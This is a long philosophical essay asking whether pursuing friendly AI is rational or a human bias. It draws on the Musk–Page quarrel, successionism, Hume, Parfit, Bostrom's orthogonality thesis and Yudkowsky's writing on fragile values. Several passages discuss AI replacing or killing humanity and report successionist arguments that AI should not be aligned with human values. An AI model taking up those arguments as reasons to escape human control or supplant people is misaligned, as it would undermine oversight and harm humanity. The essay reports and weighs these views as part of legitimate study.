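# Is the pursuit of friendly AI a rational goal or a human bias?

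## The question and the terms it uses

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence whose goals lead it to benefit people. Many people who build or study AI want any very capable system to be friendly. Critics call this wish a prejudice in favour of our own kind. They ask why the future should belong to humans or follow human values if machines come to think and feel. Some defenders answer that a judge with no stake in humanity would also want friendly AI. Others hold that loyalty to humanity doesn't need such a judge's approval.

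The dispute became widely known through a quarrel between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page described a future in which humans would merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". According to Walter Isaacson's biography, as reported in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Musk replied, "Well yes, I am pro-human," and added with an expletive that he liked humanity.

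The details of the argument are less certain than the retellings suggest. Isaacson dates it to a party in 2013. Musk, testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, dated it to 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. That story suits Musk, who accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission, though Metz and colleagues also spoke to two guests at the party. The accounts also define the insult differently. Metz and colleagues take a specieist to be a person who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. *The control key* (2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography, defines the word as someone "biased in favor of their own species". The newspaper's definition only describes a preference, but "biased" implies that the preference is a fault, and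 whether it is one is the question at issue.

### Friendly, aligned and unaligned AI

The term "friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses it for AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that act in ways that benefit humans rather than harm them. Yudkowsky defined friendliness as behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, and did not assume that a friendly machine would have a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

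Yudkowsky wrote that if you ask twenty futurists which behaviour is friendly, you get twenty answers. He thought some of this disagreement was about facts. He imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. He set a higher standard for deeper disagreements. A "truly perfect" friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was. It would also relieve them of the worry that friendliness was the wrong thing to ask for. He listed "lack of obvious bias" among the features that draw people towards one morality over another as they grow up.

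The worry about prejudice is as old as the term "friendly AI", and Yudkowsky hoped for a machine that could correct its makers' prejudices. He was describing an ideal, however, and set aside design trade-offs. He also treated some points as fixed, such as not killing off humans. A critic can reply that any prejudice would lie in exactly those points.

Aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want. Alignment is usually described more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell as holding that the central challenge of advanced AI is to match machine objectives to human values. But what people want isn't always good for them or for others. An AI that helps a dictator stay in power is aligned with the dictator, but hardly anyone would call it friendly.

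Unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend, whatever the moral worth of those goals. If a company built a system to sell advertising and it worked on curing malaria instead, it would be unaligned. Being unaligned therefore doesn't by itself imply a bad future, and much of the later argument is about whether one would follow.

A final goal is something wanted for its own sake. Chin and colleagues describe goals as forming a hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher ones; a final goal is at the top. Friendly AI can be a final goal or serve a higher one. One person wants it because she thinks it is the most likely route to a good future for every being that can feel. Another wants humans to flourish and has no further reason. Evidence that friendly AI is a poor route to such a future would change the first person's mind but not the second's.

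### Four claims in one dispute

People on both sides tend to run together four claims that need different kinds of support:

- a prediction: advanced AIs will have values unlike ours;
- an evaluation: a future run by AIs would be worse than one run by humans;
- a preference: we want a human future, whatever its comparative worth;
- a policy: we should align AI with human aims, or delay it.

Each of the four claims can be held without the others, as four imaginary friends illustrate. Ana expects AIs to have alien values, but she thinks a future under them would be no worse, does not mind who inherits it and sees no reason to interfere. Ben thinks AIs will copy human values closely but feel nothing, so a future in their hands would be worse. He has no attachment to humans as such, and he opposes both alignment work and delay because he thinks AIs will never run anything. Chloe expects AIs to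 have values like ours and a future as good as any we could make. She would still prefer that the future were ours, but she does not see this as a reason to hold anyone back. Dev has no opinion on the other three claims, but he wants a delay to keep the choice open until people know more.

The Napa quarrel involved all four. Musk's claim that machines would destroy humanity was a prediction. In Isaacson's version, he also made an evaluation, calling human consciousness a precious flicker of light that we should not let go out. Page disputed this by asking why a machine's consciousness, if it were possible, would not be just as valuable. Musk's statement "I am pro-human" expresses a preference, which he could have kept even if Page had been right about value. The policy followed within months, when Musk helped found OpenAI. Page's insult bears most directly on the preference. He would have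 needed evidence about what machines will do to refute the prediction.

Page's position, at least as the reporters paraphrase it, similarly shifts between two senses of "best". When many intelligences compete and "the best" win, the winners may be the strongest competitors or the most worthwhile beings, and nothing guarantees that these are the same. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which is about technologists untroubled by the prospect of AI pushing humanity aside, quotes an essay that accuses them of a version of "might makes right". The accusation is fair against anyone who argues that winning proves worth, but it doesn't apply to those who think, on other grounds, that digital consciousness is worth as much as biological consciousness.

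The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that Musk and Page were closer on values than they seem. He had thought the gap unbridgeable until he imagined two futures. In the hopeful one, AIs with recognisable hopes live peacefully beside humans for a while, then settle the galaxy with their own art, philosophy and political squabbles. In the grim one, a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, and nothing conscious remains. Alexander could side with Page if he believed in the first future and with Musk if he believed in the second, and he expects the default to fall somewhere between them. On this view, much of the quarrel is about what will happen, but people mistake it for a clash of ultimate values.

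It is also easy to read one claim into another. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has little left to do. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took him to mean that humanity fulfils its purpose by building AI that tramples it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, in which he is still concerned about safety. By December he was saying that he wanted both humanity and AI to flourish, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). Taken literally, the post is a value judgement that the spread of superintelligence would be a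 success. It leaves open whether Musk would accept human extinction to achieve this, although his metaphor is not reassuring.

Predictions are also mistaken for preferences. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over everyone permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her. It would be a mistake to count him among those who want humans to hand over power, whatever one thinks of his decision to keep building the AI.

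### What "bias" can mean

Impartiality is giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Partiality is giving extra weight to someone because of their relation to oneself, as parents do with their children. A bias is a tendency that conflicts with the agent's own standards of evidence or value, so partiality towards humanity is a bias only in someone whose principles forbid it. Two people can want friendly AI equally strongly and for the same reason, and only one of them may be biased.

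Speciesism is giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The word is normally used in arguments about animals, but writers in this debate extend it to differences in what a mind is made of, cells or silicon. This wider use has caused some confusion. When Musk told Fox News in April 2023 that he was "fully a specist", Fox Business explained the term as favouring humans over other mammals. The columnist who applauded him in spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) recognised that he was talking about machines.

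The word "merely" is important in the definition. A person who gives no weight to an AI's interests because she doubts that it feels anything has a reason other than species, so she may be wrong about the AI without being a speciesist. Alexander gives a harder case, in which an alien fleet is on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are far more advanced than we are, but they are conscious, distinct individuals with hopes like ours. He thinks that humans should resist if they can, and bets that even Page would agree. Alexander compares calling this speciesist to calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, which would be a very strange use of the word. His reason for resisting is that the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, and the aliens could claim the same rights against us. The case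 therefore covers replacement by force, but not a future in which humans dwindle peacefully while AIs prosper. Alexander says that he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to impose it.

Critics who call the pursuit of friendly AI a bias may mean any of three things. The first is error, a false belief with a non-rational cause, as when someone expects AIs to be malevolent because he has watched films about killer robots. The second is inconsistency, as when someone says that equal interests deserve equal weight but discounts the interests of a digital mind she believes to be just as sensitive as her own. The third is partiality, a preference for one's own kind, which need not involve a mistake.

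The charge needs a different reply in each case. Evidence about AI can correct the error. Inconsistency requires a change, but the woman can drop either the discount or the principle, and logic doesn't determine which. Neither evidence nor logic can correct partiality, and a critic who wants to condemn it needs a moral argument that favouring one's own kind is wrong. Musk's cheerful confession on television admitted only partiality, so it does not prove that his fears about AI were irrational.

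People who welcome the replacement of humanity by AI can also be suspected of bias. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 essay, says that progress in AI and its risks are painful to think about, and predicts that people will find relief in ideologies that present this replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. If someone came to welcome replacement this way, their belief has a non-rational cause, like a fear of AI that comes from films about killer robots, but the belief might still be true.

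### Successionism and the main positions

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel met a group of successionists in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", and described them in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She uses "AI successionism" for a stronger view, whose adherents think that AIs could become our moral superiors, that it is therefore wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values, and that humanity should hand over the world to them even if humans die out as a result.

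The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it now. If AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, should we not let it? The argument depends on a prediction, that AIs will be conscious, and an evaluation, that such experience is worth as much as ours or more, no matter who has it. Samuel disputes the evaluation, writing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". That is a good reason for humans not to count themselves as mere torches, but it helps less in weighing humans against AIs, because a conscious AI would presumably be valuable to itself.

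Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and she considers the view highly influential. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to say that AI should remain a tool. The guests who welcomed a successor also differed. Transhumanists want to use technology to remake the human species and keep some version of it going, while posthumanists want descendants who move beyond humanity altogether.

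Émile Torres, a persistent critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, sees that variety as the problem with the word. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that readers who hear only about AI successionists will assume that nobody else in the technology industry wants something to replace our species. Torres argues that many who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to take over, provided that these are humans who have transformed themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. According to Torres, they want aligned AI because it would help them do this. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes Altman's recent statement that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them", alongside a 2017 blog post in which he wrote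 that humanity could either be a bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away or work out how to merge with it.

The objection succeeds as a point about vocabulary, because a person can want friendly AI without wanting *Homo sapiens* to continue, and vice versa. But Torres goes further, separating a "coexistence view", in which posthumans would live alongside ordinary humans, from a "replacement view", in which posthumans would supplant them. Torres argues that coexistence is wholly implausible because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. This prediction about posthuman behavior may be right, and it closely resembles what many people fear from AI. But it cannot show that those who hope for coexistence secretly prefer human extinction, and Torres concedes that another of Torres's examples, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, would probably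 never say in public that our species should die out.

The main positions on friendly AI differ mainly in which of the four claims they accept. Impartial defenders base the policy on the evaluation that a future run by unaligned AI would probably contain far less of value, no matter who judges it. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and ethics of AI, replies that impartial reasoning gives little support for preferring human control to control by unaligned AI. The economist Robin Hanson suspects that people's fears about AI are mostly fears they would have about any unfamiliar descendants. Defenders of loyalty base their case on the preference and deny that it needs an impartial justification. Successionists reject the preference, and those whom Samuel describes also reject the policy of alignment. Alexander would accept a good successor, meaning an AI or AI civilisation that could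 be given control of the future without great moral loss, but he does not expect one to appear by default. He thinks that making one would take the same work as making an AI that people could trust to decide humanity's fate.

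## Whether a final goal can be irrational

If a person wants friendly AI as a means to something else, her goal is rational in the way that taking an umbrella is rational when it looks like rain. She may be wrong about the weather, but everyone knows how to check. It is much less clear what "rational" could mean if she wants friendly AI, or the human future it would protect, for its own sake, because a final goal serves no further purpose.

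### Hume, and the man who ignored Tuesdays

The classic argument that final goals cannot be irrational comes from the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume thought that we use reasoning to trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to discover causes and effects. He argued that neither moves a person to act unless the person already wants something. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", by which he meant desires and emotions of every kind.

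Hume also argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world and may do so wrongly, but a desire doesn't represent anything. He thought anger is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot contradict the truth. He allowed that we may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't work, but even then the fault lies in the judgement. Without such a fault, he saw nothing unreasonable even in a man who would rather let the whole world be destroyed than have his finger scratched.

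On Hume's view, it is not a mistake to want humans to keep control of the future for its own sake, or to want machines to take over. But Hume also warned that calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, disturb the mind so little that people take them for conclusions of reason. People with either goal can make this error. For example, someone who feels no hatred of machines and no great fervour for humanity may suppose that reason alone led her to want friendly AI, when Hume would say that a calm desire did.

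In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) thought that Hume's view fails to rule out some irrational preferences. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, which he never cares about. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is just a name in a calendar, so Hume could find no false belief to correct. Parfit replied that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. He argued that the man has no reason to prefer an agony because it will happen on a Tuesday, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

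A follower of Hume can adopt the more careful theory that people have reason to do what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Parfit imagined a clear-headed man who had a doomsday machine and still preferred the world's destruction to a scratched finger. On this theory, it would be rational for him to use the machine. The theorist could insist that nobody with such a desire is thinking clearly, but if that is true by definition, he has conceded that some desires are irrational in themselves.

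The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man who ignores Tuesdays, and Richard Chappell answered her in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As he describes it, her defence concerns Indy, an agent whose indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. Indy feels Tuesday's pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals. If that means he doesn't really suffer, it is sensible for him to book the operation for Tuesday, but Chappell objects that he is then avoiding suffering like everyone else. To test whether Indy is truly indifferent, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and a machine that will make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would make him look as irrational as Parfit's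 man. Chappell explains well what the example has to include, but the verdict of irrationality still rests on an intuition that a determined Humean can reject.

Parfit also described a Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares about people up to a mile away but is indifferent to the suffering of anyone farther away. In *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), Chappell considers this as crazy as indifference to future Tuesdays, because it fails to treat like cases alike. A critic of friendly AI might say the same of a person who cares about minds made of cells but not about equally sensitive minds made of silicon.

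One of Chappell's readers objected that this demand for coherence has no natural stopping point. If it is arbitrary to leave out Tuesdays, it is arbitrary to leave out other people, then other organisms, then emotions other than happiness, until the most coherent agent is one who likes every outcome equally. Chappell answered that some distinctions matter, such as the one between happiness and misery, and that the dispute is about which ones do. That seems right, and it means that coherence alone cannot show that anyone is biased towards humans. The critic has to argue that being human is an arbitrary basis for concern, like living within a mile, rather than a reasonable one, like being someone's child. Parfit's view allows the comparison with a child. On the theory of rationality he was defending, a pattern of concern is not irrational merely because it is not impartial, and people may rationally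 care more about those they love or the causes they are committed to. He thought there were countless partial concerns of this kind, but claimed only that some of them are rational.

### Intelligence without good goals

Even if some goals are irrational, a very capable mind might have them. This follows from the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, orthogonal (at right angles) to each other, on which every point is a possible mind.

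Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom accepts a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

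Hume's view supports the thesis, because if beliefs never motivate by themselves, a machine could learn any amount about morality without coming to care about it. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs about what is good do motivate, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire. Bostrom uses Parfit's man to show that irrationality need not limit intelligence, since the man may be irrational but could still be superb at arranging for all his operations to fall on Tuesdays.

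The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* says people misread "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which would make alignment look extremely unlikely. It argues that the usual arguments show only that almost no pairing of intelligence and goal is contradictory or physically impossible. Stuart Armstrong's more practical argument, summarised in *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, is that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. But people who could build a machine with terrible goals might choose not to, so predicting the goals of actual machines requires looking at how people make them.

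Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, which opposes the hope that some moral argument is so good that every possible mind would have to accept it. He begins by arguing that there are roughly two to the power of a trillion minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This is suggestive at best, because a claim can hold for infinitely many cases, as does the claim that no even number above two is prime.

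His stronger argument starts from the premise that a mind is a physical system, and that accepting an argument is a physical event inside it. Suppose a mind accepts an argument when a certain transistor puts out three volts. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little grey man who climbs out at the crucial moment and sets the output to minus three volts, so that this mind would not accept the argument however good it was.

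Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that looks over the program and overrules the bad parts. But the program is the AI itself, not a set of instructions handed to it. If you remove every assumption a mind starts with, you are left with a rock rather than a perfectly open-minded philosopher. Whether an argument compels a mind therefore depends on how that mind works.

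Someone could build a mind that refuses to accept that 7 is prime, but 7 would still be prime. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about probability. Suppose two minds draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7, using Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of red balls and two to the total. The other started with a different assumption about the barrel and arrives at 2/7. Both follow the laws of probability, and Yudkowsky denies that this makes probability arbitrary. By the same reasoning, there could be moral truths that some minds would never accept. He argues against relying on those truths to guide a machine that nobody built to follow them.

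### The realist reply

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. *Implications of Moral Realism on AI Safety* applies this to goals, holding that it is correct to want some things and incorrect to want others. On this view, a perfectly rational agent would pursue only the correct ones, so the orthogonality thesis is false, or at least weaker than people usually claim. If so, aligning a superintelligence with human goals might force it to adopt our mistakes about what to want when it could otherwise have avoided them.

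*Value Convergence Through Rational Inquiry* gives the example of a superintelligence that appears in the 1800s and permits slavery without question. If it served slaveholders, it would be aligned with them, but hardly anyone today would call that a success. The example is powerful even without moral realism. Enslaved people objected to slavery at the time, and an AI that served them too would not have permitted it. Some slaveholders might also have changed their minds if they had learned more and thought for longer. The example therefore counts against aligning AI with the unexamined wishes of whoever is in charge, which is narrower than aligning it with human values in general.

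A realist who expects a superintelligence to become good if people leave it alone needs four premises:

- some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes;
- a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these truths;
- knowing a moral truth moves a mind to act on it;
- this motive would be strong enough to defeat the mind's other goals.

Moral internalism is the view that judging something to be right brings some motivation to do it. This assumption is easy to overlook because decent people usually feel some pull towards what they think is right. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung separates internalism from moral realism and considers whether the two together would guarantee a moral superintelligence. If internalism is false, a machine could know every moral truth as a historian of religion knows a thousand commandments, and feel bound by none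 of them. Dung also considers the possibility that a machine could not have intelligence without moral reasoning, or moral reasoning without intelligence. But a swindler also benefits from understanding what people think is right, so skill at moral reasoning would still not guarantee good motives.

Chappell, a realist about reasons, gives some support to the doubters. When his reader demanded a proof that any possible mind would accept, he replied that no law of physics guarantees that people will recognise good reasons when they come across them. This is a fair defence of realism, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will see the moral truth for itself, because if good reasons can fail to move a person who has heard them, they may also fail to move a machine.

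*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out a large part of the range of possible minds. Bostrom can answer that a machine might lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp these truths fully. He then has to call a machine superintelligent even though it cannot fully grasp a whole class of facts, which some people will find strange. He accepts this because he wants to predict what machines would do, and such a machine could still plan better than anyone else.

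If any sufficiently intelligent mind would put moral truth above every other goal, alignment would do no lasting harm, because a superintelligence would abandon any mistaken goals we gave it. A realist who complains that alignment would hold it back must therefore think that it would follow moral truth if people left it alone but not if they aligned it. That may be true, especially if people keep retraining the machine whenever it departs from their wishes. But a machine left alone still starts with some goals, and it is hard to see why it would give up accidental goals for moral truth more readily than human ones.

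### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once shared the realist's hope. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he includes his younger self, "Eliezer1996", in a list of people who wanted to create an AI free of flawed human masters so it could arrive at virtue by itself. He tells the story in two posts from September 2008. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs a 1997 argument that he thought showed that creating a superintelligence was the right thing to do.

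The argument is about expected value, the average of an action's possible values weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and suppose that every outcome is worth nothing if it doesn't. The expected value of an action is then:

*p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best, and we can act as if life has meaning. Humans have long argued about what that meaning is without settling it, so we need a superintelligence to find out. The young Yudkowsky also answered the objection that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity is right, although we see no reason why it should be, or nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong.

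Human survival therefore mattered less to him than finding out what was right, though he still cared about it. He recalls wanting to hurry because so many lives were at stake, and because he feared that nanotechnology weapons would arrive before superintelligence and destroy all intelligent life from Earth. He trusted a superintelligence to do the right thing, and did not expect that to be killing everyone.

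Looking back, he finds more flaws than he can count. One is that the argument doesn't depend on the value being zero. If every outcome were worth 100, life would be full of meaning, but the second term would still be the same for every action. The flaw he considers fundamental is that he used "right" to mean whatever would compel any mind to act. He never stated this assumption, so he never had to defend it. It made internalism true by definition, since a mind that recognised what was right would have to do it. But a definition cannot ensure that anything compels every mind, or that people would recognise such a thing as what they mean by "right".

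*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how Yudkowsky began to have doubts in 2000. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could reply that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect their preference. But they would still have a motive to oppose his project and support another, and he had been sure that nobody had a justifiable conflict of interest over superintelligence. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably rather not die. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not have reason to regret it.

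Eliezer Yudkowsky decided to design a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. He expected this to be a small repair, but it made him think for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine. His understanding grew slowly, and by 2008 he had concluded that an AI's makers have to build friendliness into it explicitly. He soon argued in *Value is Fragile* that even a small omission could be disastrous.

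Yudkowsky wrote this account of his own mistakes from memory, years later, to teach other people a lesson. He doesn't entirely trust his reconstruction, and he says that rereading his old work would be too painful. Even if the story is accurate, it is not evidence against moral realism, because he could have given up the idea that moral truth compels every mind and still believed in moral truth. The story does count against the suspicion that everyone who wants friendly AI started from loyalty to the human species. Yudkowsky started from the hope that a superintelligence would know better than humans, and he first became troubled because his plan ignored the wishes of the people it would affect. A critic could point out that these people were all human, but there were no thinking machines to consult in 2000.

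### What this means for the charge of bias

Anti-realists deny that any moral claim is true independently of what people want or believe. An anti-realist critic can still fault a woman's wish for friendly AI if it rests on a false belief, conflicts with her own principles, or would disappear after she learned more and thought longer. If none of these applies, the critic can dislike the wish and campaign against it, but has no grounds for calling it a bias. The same is true of the goals of a consistent, well-informed successionist, and even those of a machine that wants only paperclips. The woman can still resist the machine without thinking it irrational.

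A realist critic can also say that the wish is consistent, well informed and stable, but mistaken. Perhaps the interests of machines matter as much as ours, whatever we conclude on reflection. Philosophers disagree about whether a goal can be criticised in this way. Michael Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, argues against Parfit's objections to subjectivism, the view that people's reasons depend on their desires. Realism by itself also doesn't establish who is mistaken. It might be permissible for people to favour their own kind, or a future without humans might be a terrible loss, and then the successionists would be mistaken. A realist who claims to know which view is true must also explain how she knows, given that evolution has influenced her moral beliefs.

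The realist's criticism does not depend on any prediction about AI, because a wish for friendly AI could be mistaken even if no machine ever discovered the mistake or cared about it. But if machines would not care about the moral truth, leaving their goals alone is a poor way to get them to act on it. A realist who doubts internalism should therefore want people to build machines that look for the moral truth and act on it. These machines might not be friendly, since what is morally right might not be good for people, but making them would still take deliberate work on their goals.

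## What "human values" refers to

People who want friendly AI often say it should have or serve "human values", and critics think the word "human" implies favouritism towards our species. The phrase has at least three meanings. It can mean the welfare of humans. It can mean certain goods that humans happen to value, such as conscious experience, variety, love and art, whoever enjoys them. Or it can mean people's reflective values, which are what they would value after learning more and thinking longer.

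"Human values" can refer to human welfare, the goods that humans value, or our reflective values. An AI deciding what to do with an empty planet could act differently under each meaning. If it cares about human welfare, it prepares the planet for human settlers. If it cares about the goods that humans value, it might fill the planet with digital poets who know nothing about humans. If it follows our reflective values, it tries to work out what we would want on further thought, which may be settlers, poets or an untouched planet. A critic may object that choosing human settlers is favouritism, but that objection doesn't apply to choosing the poets.

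### Human welfare

The charge of bias is most plausible when the goal is an AI that cares only about human welfare. Matthew Barnett makes this charge in *A reflection on the posts I have written*, arguing that anyone who would treat AIs as mere property, or deny them the freedom to pursue their own goals, should give a specific ethical reason beyond the fact that AIs aren't human. In his view, it isn't enough that they run on silicon, or that deep learning produced them rather than natural selection.

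Many people reply that humans are conscious and machines are not. That reason isn't speciesist, but it wouldn't apply to a conscious machine.

Someone can want an AI to benefit people without ignoring other beings, just as someone can give to a children's hospital without being prejudiced against adults. The problem arises when their interests conflict, for example if the cheapest way to serve people is to make conscious machines work without rest.

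Even a person who cares only about our species needs some idea of what is good for it. In an online debate about AI successors, one participant imagined an AI dedicated to preserving living humans, and guessed that its most efficient method would be to keep them unconscious in self-sustaining containers spread across the universe. The species would be safe, but hardly anyone would say this was good for it. To explain why, we have to mention missing goods such as experience, friendship and freedom, none of which is inherently limited to humans.

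### The goods that humans value

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for loyalty to the human species. He would welcome a galactic civilisation whose members look nothing like him even in their own imaginations, trade goods he can't imagine and live lives he could never understand. He expects a future like that if things go right, and a dull one if they go wrong.

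Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but was never bored by repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks most possible goal-directed minds would settle into some such routine. A machine whose goal is to get as much as possible of something has a reason to try new methods, because one may work better. Once further search is unlikely to be worth the effort, the machine does best to stick with the best method it has found. A person might still try a new restaurant just because it is new. Yudkowsky thinks this taste for novelty for its own sake is an accident of human evolution that other minds need not share.

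He gives two more examples. A mind might care about having certain feelings but not about whether they match reality, so it could feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody. Or a machine that isn't conscious might make real discoveries and enjoy none of them, though he isn't sure that this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission could ruin the future, not that every one would.

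*Losing the Future*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against expecting a superintelligence to pick up the missing values by itself. Our neurons aren't the fastest possible computers, and our blood doesn't carry as much oxygen as blood could. The main reason to expect a particular feature of life or minds in the distant future is that something wants it there. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that the universe won't end up a happy place if whatever takes over doesn't want happiness for its own sake.

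On whether it is a bias to want these goods, Yudkowsky admits that they come from our particular history, but he thinks that critics who want a less provincial future also rely on human values. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would not seek a wonderful and mysterious universe. Anyone who would be sorry to see the galaxy turned into paperclips is judging that outcome by a standard that comes from the kind of brain she has.

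A critic can share some of Yudkowsky's standards without sharing all of them. A total utilitarian, for example, thinks the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. They might be delighted by a mind that replays a perfect experience for ever, and might regard the demand for variety as a human taste that Yudkowsky has mistaken for a requirement of a good future. Value looks more fragile to people who think many separate goods are essential than to people who recognise only one.

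A reader of *Value is Fragile* suggested a different simplification, that human values may serve a simpler aim. The reader compared them to the formula of some 8,000 parts that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions. Nobody needs to preserve those parts, the reader argued, because anyone who knows that the aim is to win at chess could build another formula that works as well. Another reader answered that if Deep Blue had loved each part for its own sake, it would have had no reason to care what its programmers wanted. This answer seems right about people. Affection may have evolved because it helped our ancestors have descendants, but few people love their friends for that reason.

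According to the fragility argument, one missing value can spoil the future. Some people care much more than others about novelty or truth, so a future run by people who care too little about one of these might be spoiled too. The argument therefore doesn't favour our species as such, which helps answer the charge of bias. But this also weakens it as a defence of humanity as a group, because it doesn't support the hope that any human in charge would do.

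The goods don't have to come from humans, either. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, though he calls making such a short list a fool's errand. He says that if an alien species had evolved just these qualities independently, we might even want to be friends. "Inheritance" therefore matters to him because he doubts that the goods would appear without it, though he is less doubtful about some minds than others. In the discussion under *Value is Fragile*, he gave an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, and a medium chance of getting bored as we do. For a paperclip maximiser that people had made by accident, he lowered these ratings to medium and low. Another participant pointed out that he gave little argument for the ratings.

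Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* gives a similar list of what a successor to humanity would need, but starts from what AI might lack. He puts consciousness first, because losing it permanently might mean losing everything of value. With luck, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be conscious, but it's possible that only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which current AIs lack, but this is weak evidence that they aren't conscious, since nobody knows whether the waves are essential.

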